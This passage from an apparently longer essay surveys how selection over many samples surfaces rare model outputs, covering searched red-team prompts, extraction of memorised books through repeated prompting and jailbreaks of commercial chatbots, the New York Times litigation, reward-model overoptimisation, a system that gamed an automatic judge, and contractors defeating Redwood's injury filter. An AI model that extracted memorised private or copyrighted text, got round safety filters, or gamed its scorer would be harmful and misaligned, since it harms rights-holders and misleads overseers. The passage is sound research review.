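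In one published comparison, replies obtained through selected instructions were, on geometric average, tens of billions of times more probable under those instructions than under the distribution of genuine rare replies. Over a reply of 50 tokens, a gap that large takes only a 1.65-fold difference at each token, which could be mostly a matter of style. Still, a reply obtained through a prompt found by searching may be a poor guide to the model's own rare failures.

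A natural prompt is better evidence than an artificial one because, under the limit in Carey's comparison with quantilizers, a rarer prompt can raise the chance of a behaviour by more. If one user in a thousand sends a certain prompt and half the replies to it are harmful, at least one reply in 2,000 is harmful in ordinary use, however the tester found the prompt. So the prompt made the behaviour at most a thousand times more common than it already was. There is no useful limit on this increase for a prompt that nobody sends. Fluent wording does not make a prompt natural in this sense, because a fluent prompt can describe a situation that never arises. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own automated audits, whose scenarios often contained details tailored to the models under test. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the scenario as a test.

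In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search over categories of ordinary queries, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, rather than over single prompts. One model proposes categories, a second writes queries that fit them, and a third scores the replies. Across seven models and 12 principles of good conduct, the search consistently found categories that drew worse replies than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. In one case, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to get replies about AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list.

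Rahn and colleagues also use a filter to measure how far each query explicitly asks for bad behaviour, so that the search favours failures nobody requested. Readers can make the same check by eye on some of WeirdChat's entries. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about a moral dilemma. Nothing in the prompt was in Russian or mentioned it, so the language can't have come from the prompt.

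Changing one detail at a time can show which part of a prompt matters. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that a model disclosed wrongdoing by email 88% of the time when the recipient was the company's board but only 11% when it was a landlord, with the content unchanged. A tester who had seen only the first version might have concluded that the model discloses wrongdoing to anyone.

Paraphrasing a prompt tests how widely a finding applies. If the behaviour survives most rewordings, it depends on the situation in the prompt rather than the exact wording, and many more users might meet it than would type the exact prompt. If it disappears, the failure is narrow but may still be real, since even casual rewording can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. Paraphrasing can't detect whether the prompt itself supplied the harmful content, because an instruction to repeat a threat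 works just as well in other words.

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer to check these tests against. *AuditBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using models that researchers deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours. An investigator agent examines each model with various tools. Some of these tools use a second model to write a diverse set of prompts, then return all the replies. If the agent identifies the planted behaviour, the search has found something real. This result gives little information about false discoveries, which a tester could measure by running the same search on models with nothing planted in them.

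## Extracting memorised text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, including pages of novels and people's phone numbers. This can infringe copyright or invade someone's privacy. Researchers call such text "memorised", and use "extraction" to mean getting a model to output it.

Memorised text is the cleanest test of how well selection finds rare outputs, because the target is one fixed string that the tester already has. The tester can calculate the string's exact probability from the token probabilities in a single run of the model over the text, without sampling, as with the fixed sentence in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Replies can be checked by matching them against the text, so no judge is needed and false alarms are not a problem.

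Repeated sampling can reproduce a particular long text only if the model assigns high probability to nearly every token in it, as it does when it has memorised the text.

### Counting the attempts

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted unique sequences in a model's training data and measured how many guesses an attacker would need to recover one. Carlini and others published *Extracting training data from large language models* in 2021. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text, including a verbatim passage of more than 4,000 characters.

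The test that became standard takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether greedy decoding returns the other 50 exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with a probability. Let $p_z$ be the chance that one sampled continuation of the first half of a passage $z$ is exactly the second half. The passage is extractable with $n$ attempts and probability $p$ if the chance of at least one match in $n$ independent draws is at least $p$:

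$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ge p,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-p_z)}.$$

For example, if the model gives each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance, then $p_z=0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. It takes 135 attempts to have a 50% chance of extracting the passage, and 446 to have a 90% chance. The table shows how quickly these numbers change with the probability per token.

| Probability of each token | $p_z$ for 50 tokens | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
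|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 135 | 446 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 49,000 | about 161,000 |
| 50% | $9\times10^{-16}$ | about 780 trillion | about 2.6 quadrillion |

Hayes and colleagues applied the definition to Pythia, a family of open base models, using 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step could extract up to 9.04%, given enough attempts. More attempts can't raise that figure, because limiting the choice to 40 tokens gives the remaining emails a probability of zero. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

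Greedy decoding misses so much memorised text because a single wrong token can be enough to lose a passage. In one passage, the correct token was the most probable at every position but one, where it came second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. Sampling had a 16.2% chance of returning the whole passage, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

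Greedy decoding can also overstate how much text a user will extract in a few attempts. If a passage counts as extractable only when the user has at least an even chance of getting it, sampling from the smaller model takes more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, but a lower rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

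With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on emails that were not in the training data. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails, so luck explains little of the result. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to models that don't have to write from left to right.

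Extraction is easy to measure when the target text is known, but an attacker usually doesn't know it. Someone looking for a stranger's phone number might get a thousand replies that include the right number and be unable to tell which it is. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often check phone and credit card numbers by other means, and so filter out the wrong ones. The paper doesn't set acceptable values of $n$ and $p$, since a developer might tolerate a leaked stock phrase but not a leaked card number.

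### Books in open models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this method to measure how much of particular books a model has memorised. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. About half were chosen at random, and the rest included popular titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

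For each book, they took 100-token passages starting every ten characters and computed the probability of each passage's second half given its first. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. The table shows how much of each of two novels lies within passages that exceed three higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

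| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
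| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, the share of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised rises to about 96%. The same model had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. But most models had memorised little of most books, and even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised less than 2% of the text for most of the 200 books.

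A model can therefore have a low average rate of memorisation and still have memorised particular books nearly in full. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A company that tested random passages could truthfully report that its model rarely reproduces its training text, even though Orwell's publisher would have good reason to object.

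These figures are more likely to be too low than too high. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of preceding text instead of 50, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* they could extract rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. They also tested novels published after the model's training had ended. In one of these, the most probable of about 62,000 passages, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, had a probability of around $10^{-16}$. This is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold, so chance can't explain the passages they counted.

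Most of these measurements give the model text from the book before each passage, so extracting the whole book this way would require already having at least half of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from only its first few words. They used a deterministic search for probable continuations with Llama 3.1 70B and got a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. They describe this as an extreme case that is not representative of most books.

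### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safety training and often output filters, and outsiders usually can't see their token probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. Without token probabilities, the researchers had to judge success from the returned text, and they counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

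| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The run on Claude cost about $120, and the others cost less than $10 each. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against reading the results as a ranking. Most of their experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10% of the text or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books.

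GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. Its safeguards limited what the researchers could extract, but the model may have memorised more. All four models are now out of date. In December 2025, three months after Ahmed and colleagues had notified the companies, the extraction method still worked on some of the systems.

### The argument from typical output in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug", as Metz reported in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'* (2024). In its February 2024 motion to dismiss, the company said the newspaper's examples were highly anomalous and had taken tens of thousands of attempts to produce. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still attributes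 the examples to manipulated prompts and adds that this is "not how people use ChatGPT".

This argument from typical output may well be right about ordinary users, but it is a weak reply to the claim that the model has memorised the articles. If an unmemorised passage of 50 tokens has a chance of around $10^{-16}$ per attempt, as in Cooper and colleagues' test, the probability of producing it in 50,000 attempts is about $5\times10^{-12}$. One success with a long, distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence that the text is in the weights, provided the model didn't copy it from the prompt or look it up online. The number of attempts matters for estimating how easily other people could get the same result. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in March 2026 to make the newspaper hand over the prompts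 behind its examples.

The two sides also fought over evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion private conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, as Law360 reported. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, but lost its appeal to the district judge and complied.

OpenAI then used the sample in its defence. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, reports that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works in the 20 million conversations. That is 0.00012%, or about one conversation in 830,000. Experts for the Times and the other news publishers in the litigation found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest passages the experts identified in real conversations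 were 29 and 43 words.

With 24 hits, random sampling error is modest, and the true rate is probably between 15 and 36 per 20 million. But a rate per conversation depends mostly on what people ask, and few people ask ChatGPT for old news articles, so it is much weaker evidence of what happens when someone does. OpenAI's expert also collected more than 68,000 replies to prompts about 710 of the publishers' works and found no verbatim copying. By the $3/N$ rule, this excludes rates above about one in 23,000 for prompts of that kind.

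A very low rate can still produce many copies. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 24 in 20 million would produce about 1,200 verbatim reproductions every week.

Logs also reflect the whole service, including any filter between the model and the user. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). With the first 20 million, the total is 108 million, the same number as the conversations in which the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged reproductions, as PPC Land reports. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68.

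The publishers dispute how complete the logs are. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it could search ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the request rests on routine practices and mischaracterises events. If the deleted conversations differed from the ones OpenAI kept, even a random sample of what remains would be misleading.

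The publishers' experts also tried to force the models to copy. According to OpenAI, they used more than 250 million prompts, and models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, with an average of less than 4.4% of each of these works copied. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6% of six million is 156,000, though OpenAI presents these shares as tiny.

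Even 250 million prompts may be too few to find all the memorised text. The case covers roughly 10.8 million works, so an even spread gives about 23 prompts per work. A passage with a $p_z$ of 0.5% has only an 11% chance of appearing in 23 attempts. The experts could avoid this problem by computing the probabilities directly for any model whose token probabilities they could see.

Both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide central questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI on ChatGPT's outputs, because they want a decision on sanctions first.

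### What users receive and what the model contains

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. This last factor depends heavily on what users ordinarily receive, since a copy that almost nobody sees can't replace many sales. OpenAI therefore argues that rare and isolated reproductions don't count against it. It compares the 4.4% figure with an earlier case over Google Books, which Google won even though the authors' experts had extracted 16% of a book.

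The publishers reply that OpenAI has the burden of proof on market harm, and that chatbot answers serve the same purpose as their articles, which is to deliver news. If they are right about the shared purpose, the rate of verbatim copying doesn't measure most of the harm. They also emphasise that OpenAI copied the articles whole, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI answers that what matters is how much reaches the user. The copying for training happened before the model produced any output, so no output rate can show that it didn't happen.

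Responsibility for a particular infringing reply may depend on how hard it was to get. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts are enough, and weaker if a user runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy. OpenAI's point about the number of attempts is strongest here. However, as with harmful requests, the attempts can be spread across many users, so someone who tried only once may receive a rare copy.

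Whether the model itself is an illegal copy depends on what its weights contain. GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies can be infringing copies. Simple prompts had been enough to make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

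In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a US company that generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again treated memorisation in the model as copying. They compared it to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, so courts in different countries may continue to disagree.

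The Munich approach largely rules out the argument from typical output. If memorised lyrics in the weights are already a copy, they are a copy however rarely users receive them. An output filter can't remove that copy because it changes only what users receive.

American courts have been less receptive to the idea that a model is a copy. In the two rulings that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, the judges held that training can be fair use, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues' measurements could supply such evidence for a few books and models, but they would weaken many other claims. A model's memorisation of *Harry Potter* does not help someone whose book it has barely memorised. For the same reason, Cooper and colleagues doubt that authors can bring claims about memorisation as a single group.

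The question matters most for open models, because distributing the weights could then count as distributing the books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and a court could order infringing copies destroyed. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they are also wary of protecting every open model, since developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate texts from the training data.

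## When a scorer does the selecting

Someone testing for memorised text already has the text and can check each reply against it. Selection can do more when nobody has the target yet but a program can test for it, as a proof checker tests whether a proof is valid. A user with such a program can sample thousands of replies and keep one that is better than almost anything the model writes in a single try.

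*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how large this effect can be. They drew up to 10,000 solutions to each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, they drew 250 per problem. All the models in the table are now well out of date.

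| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% |

With 250 attempts and a suite of tests, a weaker model beat the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which was 43%. Selection could also save money. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the problems, while a single attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% and cost 3.6 times as much.

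Lucky guesses probably account for part of the Pythia figure. Many answers in that benchmark are small whole numbers, and 10,000 guesses will include a lot of them. Every Pythia model scored zero on the programming contests, where a guess can't pass the tests, though Brown and colleagues suspect these models had seen too little code in training.

Without a checker, most of the gain from extra attempts disappears. On the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting the most common answer, and selecting the one a trained scorer rated highest. Over the same range, the largest improvement from these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. Extra attempts help a majority vote only by making it clearer which answer the model gives most often, so a vote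 can't find a correct answer that is rare.

Even a perfect scorer gives diminishing returns, because the model still writes every candidate and the N-fold limit applies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ replies is on average about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean when $N$ is very large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that no selection method can do better than picking that reply. The exact averages, rounded, are 2.5 standard deviations for 100 draws, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

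### Reusing the best attempts

FunSearch (2024) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, get further by building on the outputs they select. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, and an evaluator supplied by the user scores the result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool of starting points for further changes. The software also keeps the pool varied, for example by evolving several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out approaches that might turn out better.

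Reuse avoids the N-fold limit in the same way as staged selection. Suppose one proposed change in 100 is an improvement. Twenty improvements, each building on the last, then take about 2,000 proposals, even if the model would not write the final program in any practical number of draws from the original prompt. This kind of selection can therefore produce work well beyond what the model usually writes. For example, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions that researchers used AlphaEvolve to establish new results on how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain problems, including a version of the travelling-salesman problem.

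The loop needs an evaluator that gives a slightly better program a slightly better score, since a pass-or-fail score would give no credit for the first nineteen improvements. Designing the evaluator takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The choice of language model may matter less. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks and reports good results for the cost with openly available models. But it did not run both systems on equal budgets, so this is weak evidence about how much the model contributes.

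### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Besides the limit that false positives place on accuracy, Stroebl and colleagues studied how many attempts to make when a faulty program that passes its tests does damage. They sampled 200 programs for each HumanEval task, assigning a benefit of 1 to a correct program and a penalty between 0 and 8 to a faulty one that passed the tests. Even when computation carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero for a weak model if the penalty for faulty programs was high.

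A short calculation explains why. If a share $s$ of the programs that pass are correct and each faulty one costs $c$, another attempt is worthwhile on average only if

$$s-c(1-s)>0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad s>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, more than 80% of the accepted programs must be correct for the benefit to outweigh the harm. That share tends to fall with more attempts, because the problems still unsolved after several tries are usually the hard ones. In the mathematics experiment by Rao and colleagues, wrong answers rose above a third of those accepted after the second attempt, so a user should stop after two if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good.

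Faulty programs that passed the tests were also worse in ways the tests didn't measure. For every model, they followed the instructions on naming, comments and line length less well than correct programs did.

### Scores that stop tracking quality

Helpfulness and good writing have no test suite, so developers train a second model to score them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when replies are heavily selected for such a score. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter scorer instead and called its ratings the "gold" score. They trained smaller scorers on the gold scorer's choices between pairs of replies, used each one to pick the best of $n$ replies, and checked the gold score of the reply it picked.

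The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller scorer's own ratings kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Gao and colleagues calculate with the usual formula, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. The gain in gold score was close to

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the scorer's errors cancel the gain. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, it peaks at 0.8 standard deviations after about 150 draws, falls to 0.53 at 60,000 draws, and reaches zero at 24 million. Beyond that, the selected reply is worse on average than an unselected one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

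Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, replies with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than the difference in scores. If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality on average. For quality to fall, the highest scores must be especially unreliable.

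Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe one way this can happen. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ scores from a bell curve is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the spread matters more than the mean once $n$ is large. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first and later gets worse. The two maxima meet after roughly $n^\star$ draws, where

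$$\ln n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

For example, if right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is around 270,000 draws when the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, around 260 when it is 1.3, and 7 when it is 1.5. A user would have to know the spread very precisely to rely on the turning point. Yano and colleagues propose to estimate the spread without knowing which answers are right, by splitting the scores into two groups and treating the higher-scoring group as correct. This works only if the scorer gives right answers higher scores on average.

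*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible curves for true quality: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise and then a fall, and a fall and then a rise. It presents a proof that the curve for best-of-N can change direction at most once, whatever the measure of true quality, but that claim is too strong. Suppose the only good replies are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of returning a good one is 10% with one draw, 11% with two, 1.5% with ten and 63% with a thousand. So a user who sees quality falling can't be sure that it will keep falling.

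Khalaf and colleagues reduce the damage by choosing among the draws at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In an artificial test where the scorer misjudged only the top 5% of replies, this raised true quality by about 10% over plain best-of-N once there were around 50 draws. Setting the odds requires some measurements of true quality, which the user may not have.

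Rare targets are the hardest for a scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that applies to every selection method. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary replies, and suppose the replies the user wants have a total probability of $p$. In the worst case, any method falls short of those replies in quality by at least

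$$\frac14\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{p}}.$$

A scorer that was perfect on 99.99% of replies and completely wrong about the rest would have a mean squared error of only $10^{-4}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the user wants a reply in that last 0.01%, the guaranteed shortfall is a quarter of the scale. Good average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a scorer can pick out rare replies. Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious selection method that provably doesn't get worse with more draws. In a test on school mathematics problems, its accuracy held up where best-of-N's fell.

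A scorer improves slowly with more training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with newer models, using a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%. A plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted the smallest scorer almost equally well, so the exact law is uncertain.

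A flawed score does more damage when software reuses the highest-scoring results, because one trick can carry over to every later attempt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system that revised its own prompt to score higher with an automatic judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

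Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine an extreme case of this concern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. The right intermediate level of capability gives valuable results, much as stopping at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve does. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real systems meet those conditions.

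### A filter for injuries

Filtering can also make a model safer if the filter rejects harmful text. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a filter that almost never failed. One language model, fine-tuned on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new sentence, and the software kept sampling new sentences until one passed.

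The researchers first had to define an injury. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, they gave labellers eight pages of instructions, which included counting injuries to vampires but not to zombies.

The first version of the filter was trained on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. It was then attacked in three rounds and retrained on the failures. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but passed the filter. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the filter's estimate that a passage described an injury, and suggested replacements that would lower that estimate.

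The final filter rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above 0.18%. At this strict threshold, it also rejected about a quarter of harmless text, but human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

Ziegler and colleagues then tested it on 100,033 new excerpts, and it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. The first version, with no adversarial training, had also missed two, so there was no sign that the extra training had helped with ordinary text. The training did help against deliberate attacks, raising the average time a contractor needed to find a failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

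A miss rate of two in 2,447 means that someone sampling blindly would need about 1,200 times as many draws to get an injury as they would without the filter. A contractor searching for failures needed less than half an hour to find one. As with harmful requests, a low failure rate on random samples gives little protection against a deliberate search. But the contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, so they may have found failures that the story model would almost never produce.

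Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* admits that the project fell well short of its aim and that the first announcement was too positive. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, because their instructions rewarded getting a low injury estimate from the filter rather than describing an obvious injury. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes writing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the filter put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to spot signs that the contractors had written an example. It also blames small models and too few rounds of retraining, so the project doesn't show that a much better filter is impossible.

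The filter also passed text that avoided injuries by not continuing the story. Astral Codex Ten shows a set of possible continuations of a scene with a nuclear bomb. The only one that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.

Output classifiers are now common in commercial chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic described classifiers that screen both prompts and replies, and reported that they stopped most, but not all, of the jailbreaks in its tests. The provider of a hosted service can also see when replies are blocked and close the attacker's account before they find a gap, an advantage Redwood's filter lacked. Someone who has the weights of an open model can run it without either safeguard.

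### Harms that the selector can't recognise

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they see one, and that the difficulty is examining every output. This is reasonable for injuries in a story, but even an expert may overlook a subtle security flaw in a large program. A filter trained on that expert's labels will learn to pass similar flaws.

Selecting by score can make a harm more common without anyone wanting it. Suppose one program in 10,000 skips a security check and is faster than any sound program as a result. A developer who draws 10,000 programs and keeps the fastest will get a flawed one 63% of the time. The developer's tests won't reveal the flaw unless one of them covers the missing check.

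The need to recognise the target also limits some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a dangerous task but has no expertise can't tell a workable plan from a plausible one that would fail. If one plan in 1,000 would work, choosing at random gives a one in 1,000 chance of success, however many plans the model writes. An expert who could reject 99% of the bad plans would raise that to about 9%. Testing the plans in the real world might show which ones work, but it is often slow, expensive and likely to attract attention. Attacks on software are a worrying exception, because a program can often automatically test an attack on a private copy of the software.

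A user without expertise might be unable to pick out a harmful reply that is also correct, and the repeated-sampling experiments don't measure this difficulty. That difficulty protects people only while the model's compliant replies are often wrong. If most of them are correct, the user only has to recognise that the model hasn't refused, which anyone can do.

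## What selection does to the argument from typical output

People who accept the argument from typical output can reply that the optimisation in these experiments comes from the user. Someone who sends a harmful request ten thousand times and keeps the worst reply is misusing the model, and Garfinkel's version of the argument made an exception for misuse. They can also argue that a one-in-a-million reply doesn't show a tendency in the model, since striking a typewriter's keys at random would also produce a threat eventually.

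The typewriter comparison fails because a model's user has to do far less selection. In the earlier example, a model gives a harmful answer with a total probability of $10^{-5}$, spread over $10^{40}$ possible wordings. A user needs about 100,000 draws to get it, or 17 bits of selection. If the answer is 400 characters long, a random typewriter with 27 keys would need around $10^{532}$ draws, or about 1,770 bits. The user's filtering accounts for practically all of the selection with the typewriter, but only about 1% of it with the model. The model's user decides what kind of reply to keep, but the wording and any competence in it come from the model.

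### The model alone or the model with its user

Critics conclude that assessments should cover the model together with its prompts, filters and tools. This view dates back to GPT-3, when people wrote prompts by hand and test results partly reflected the skill of the person prompting the model. Its proponents expected software to take over that person's work, and it largely has. Investigator agents write prompts, classifiers filter replies, and systems like AlphaEvolve feed the best results back to the model. The person may contribute only a goal and a way to score results.

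Defenders can reply that almost any tool would fail this standard, because a search engine with a malicious user is dangerous too. A fairer test is how much more the user can do with the model than without it. This reply is good against the repeated-sampling experiments, because a person with internet access could answer their requests in an hour or less. The reply is much weaker when a program can check the results, because selection can then produce work that the user could not have found anywhere.

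The two sides are partly answering different questions. The user's intentions matter a great deal when deciding who is to blame for a harmful reply. But a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know what people can do with them, and can't choose who uses them.

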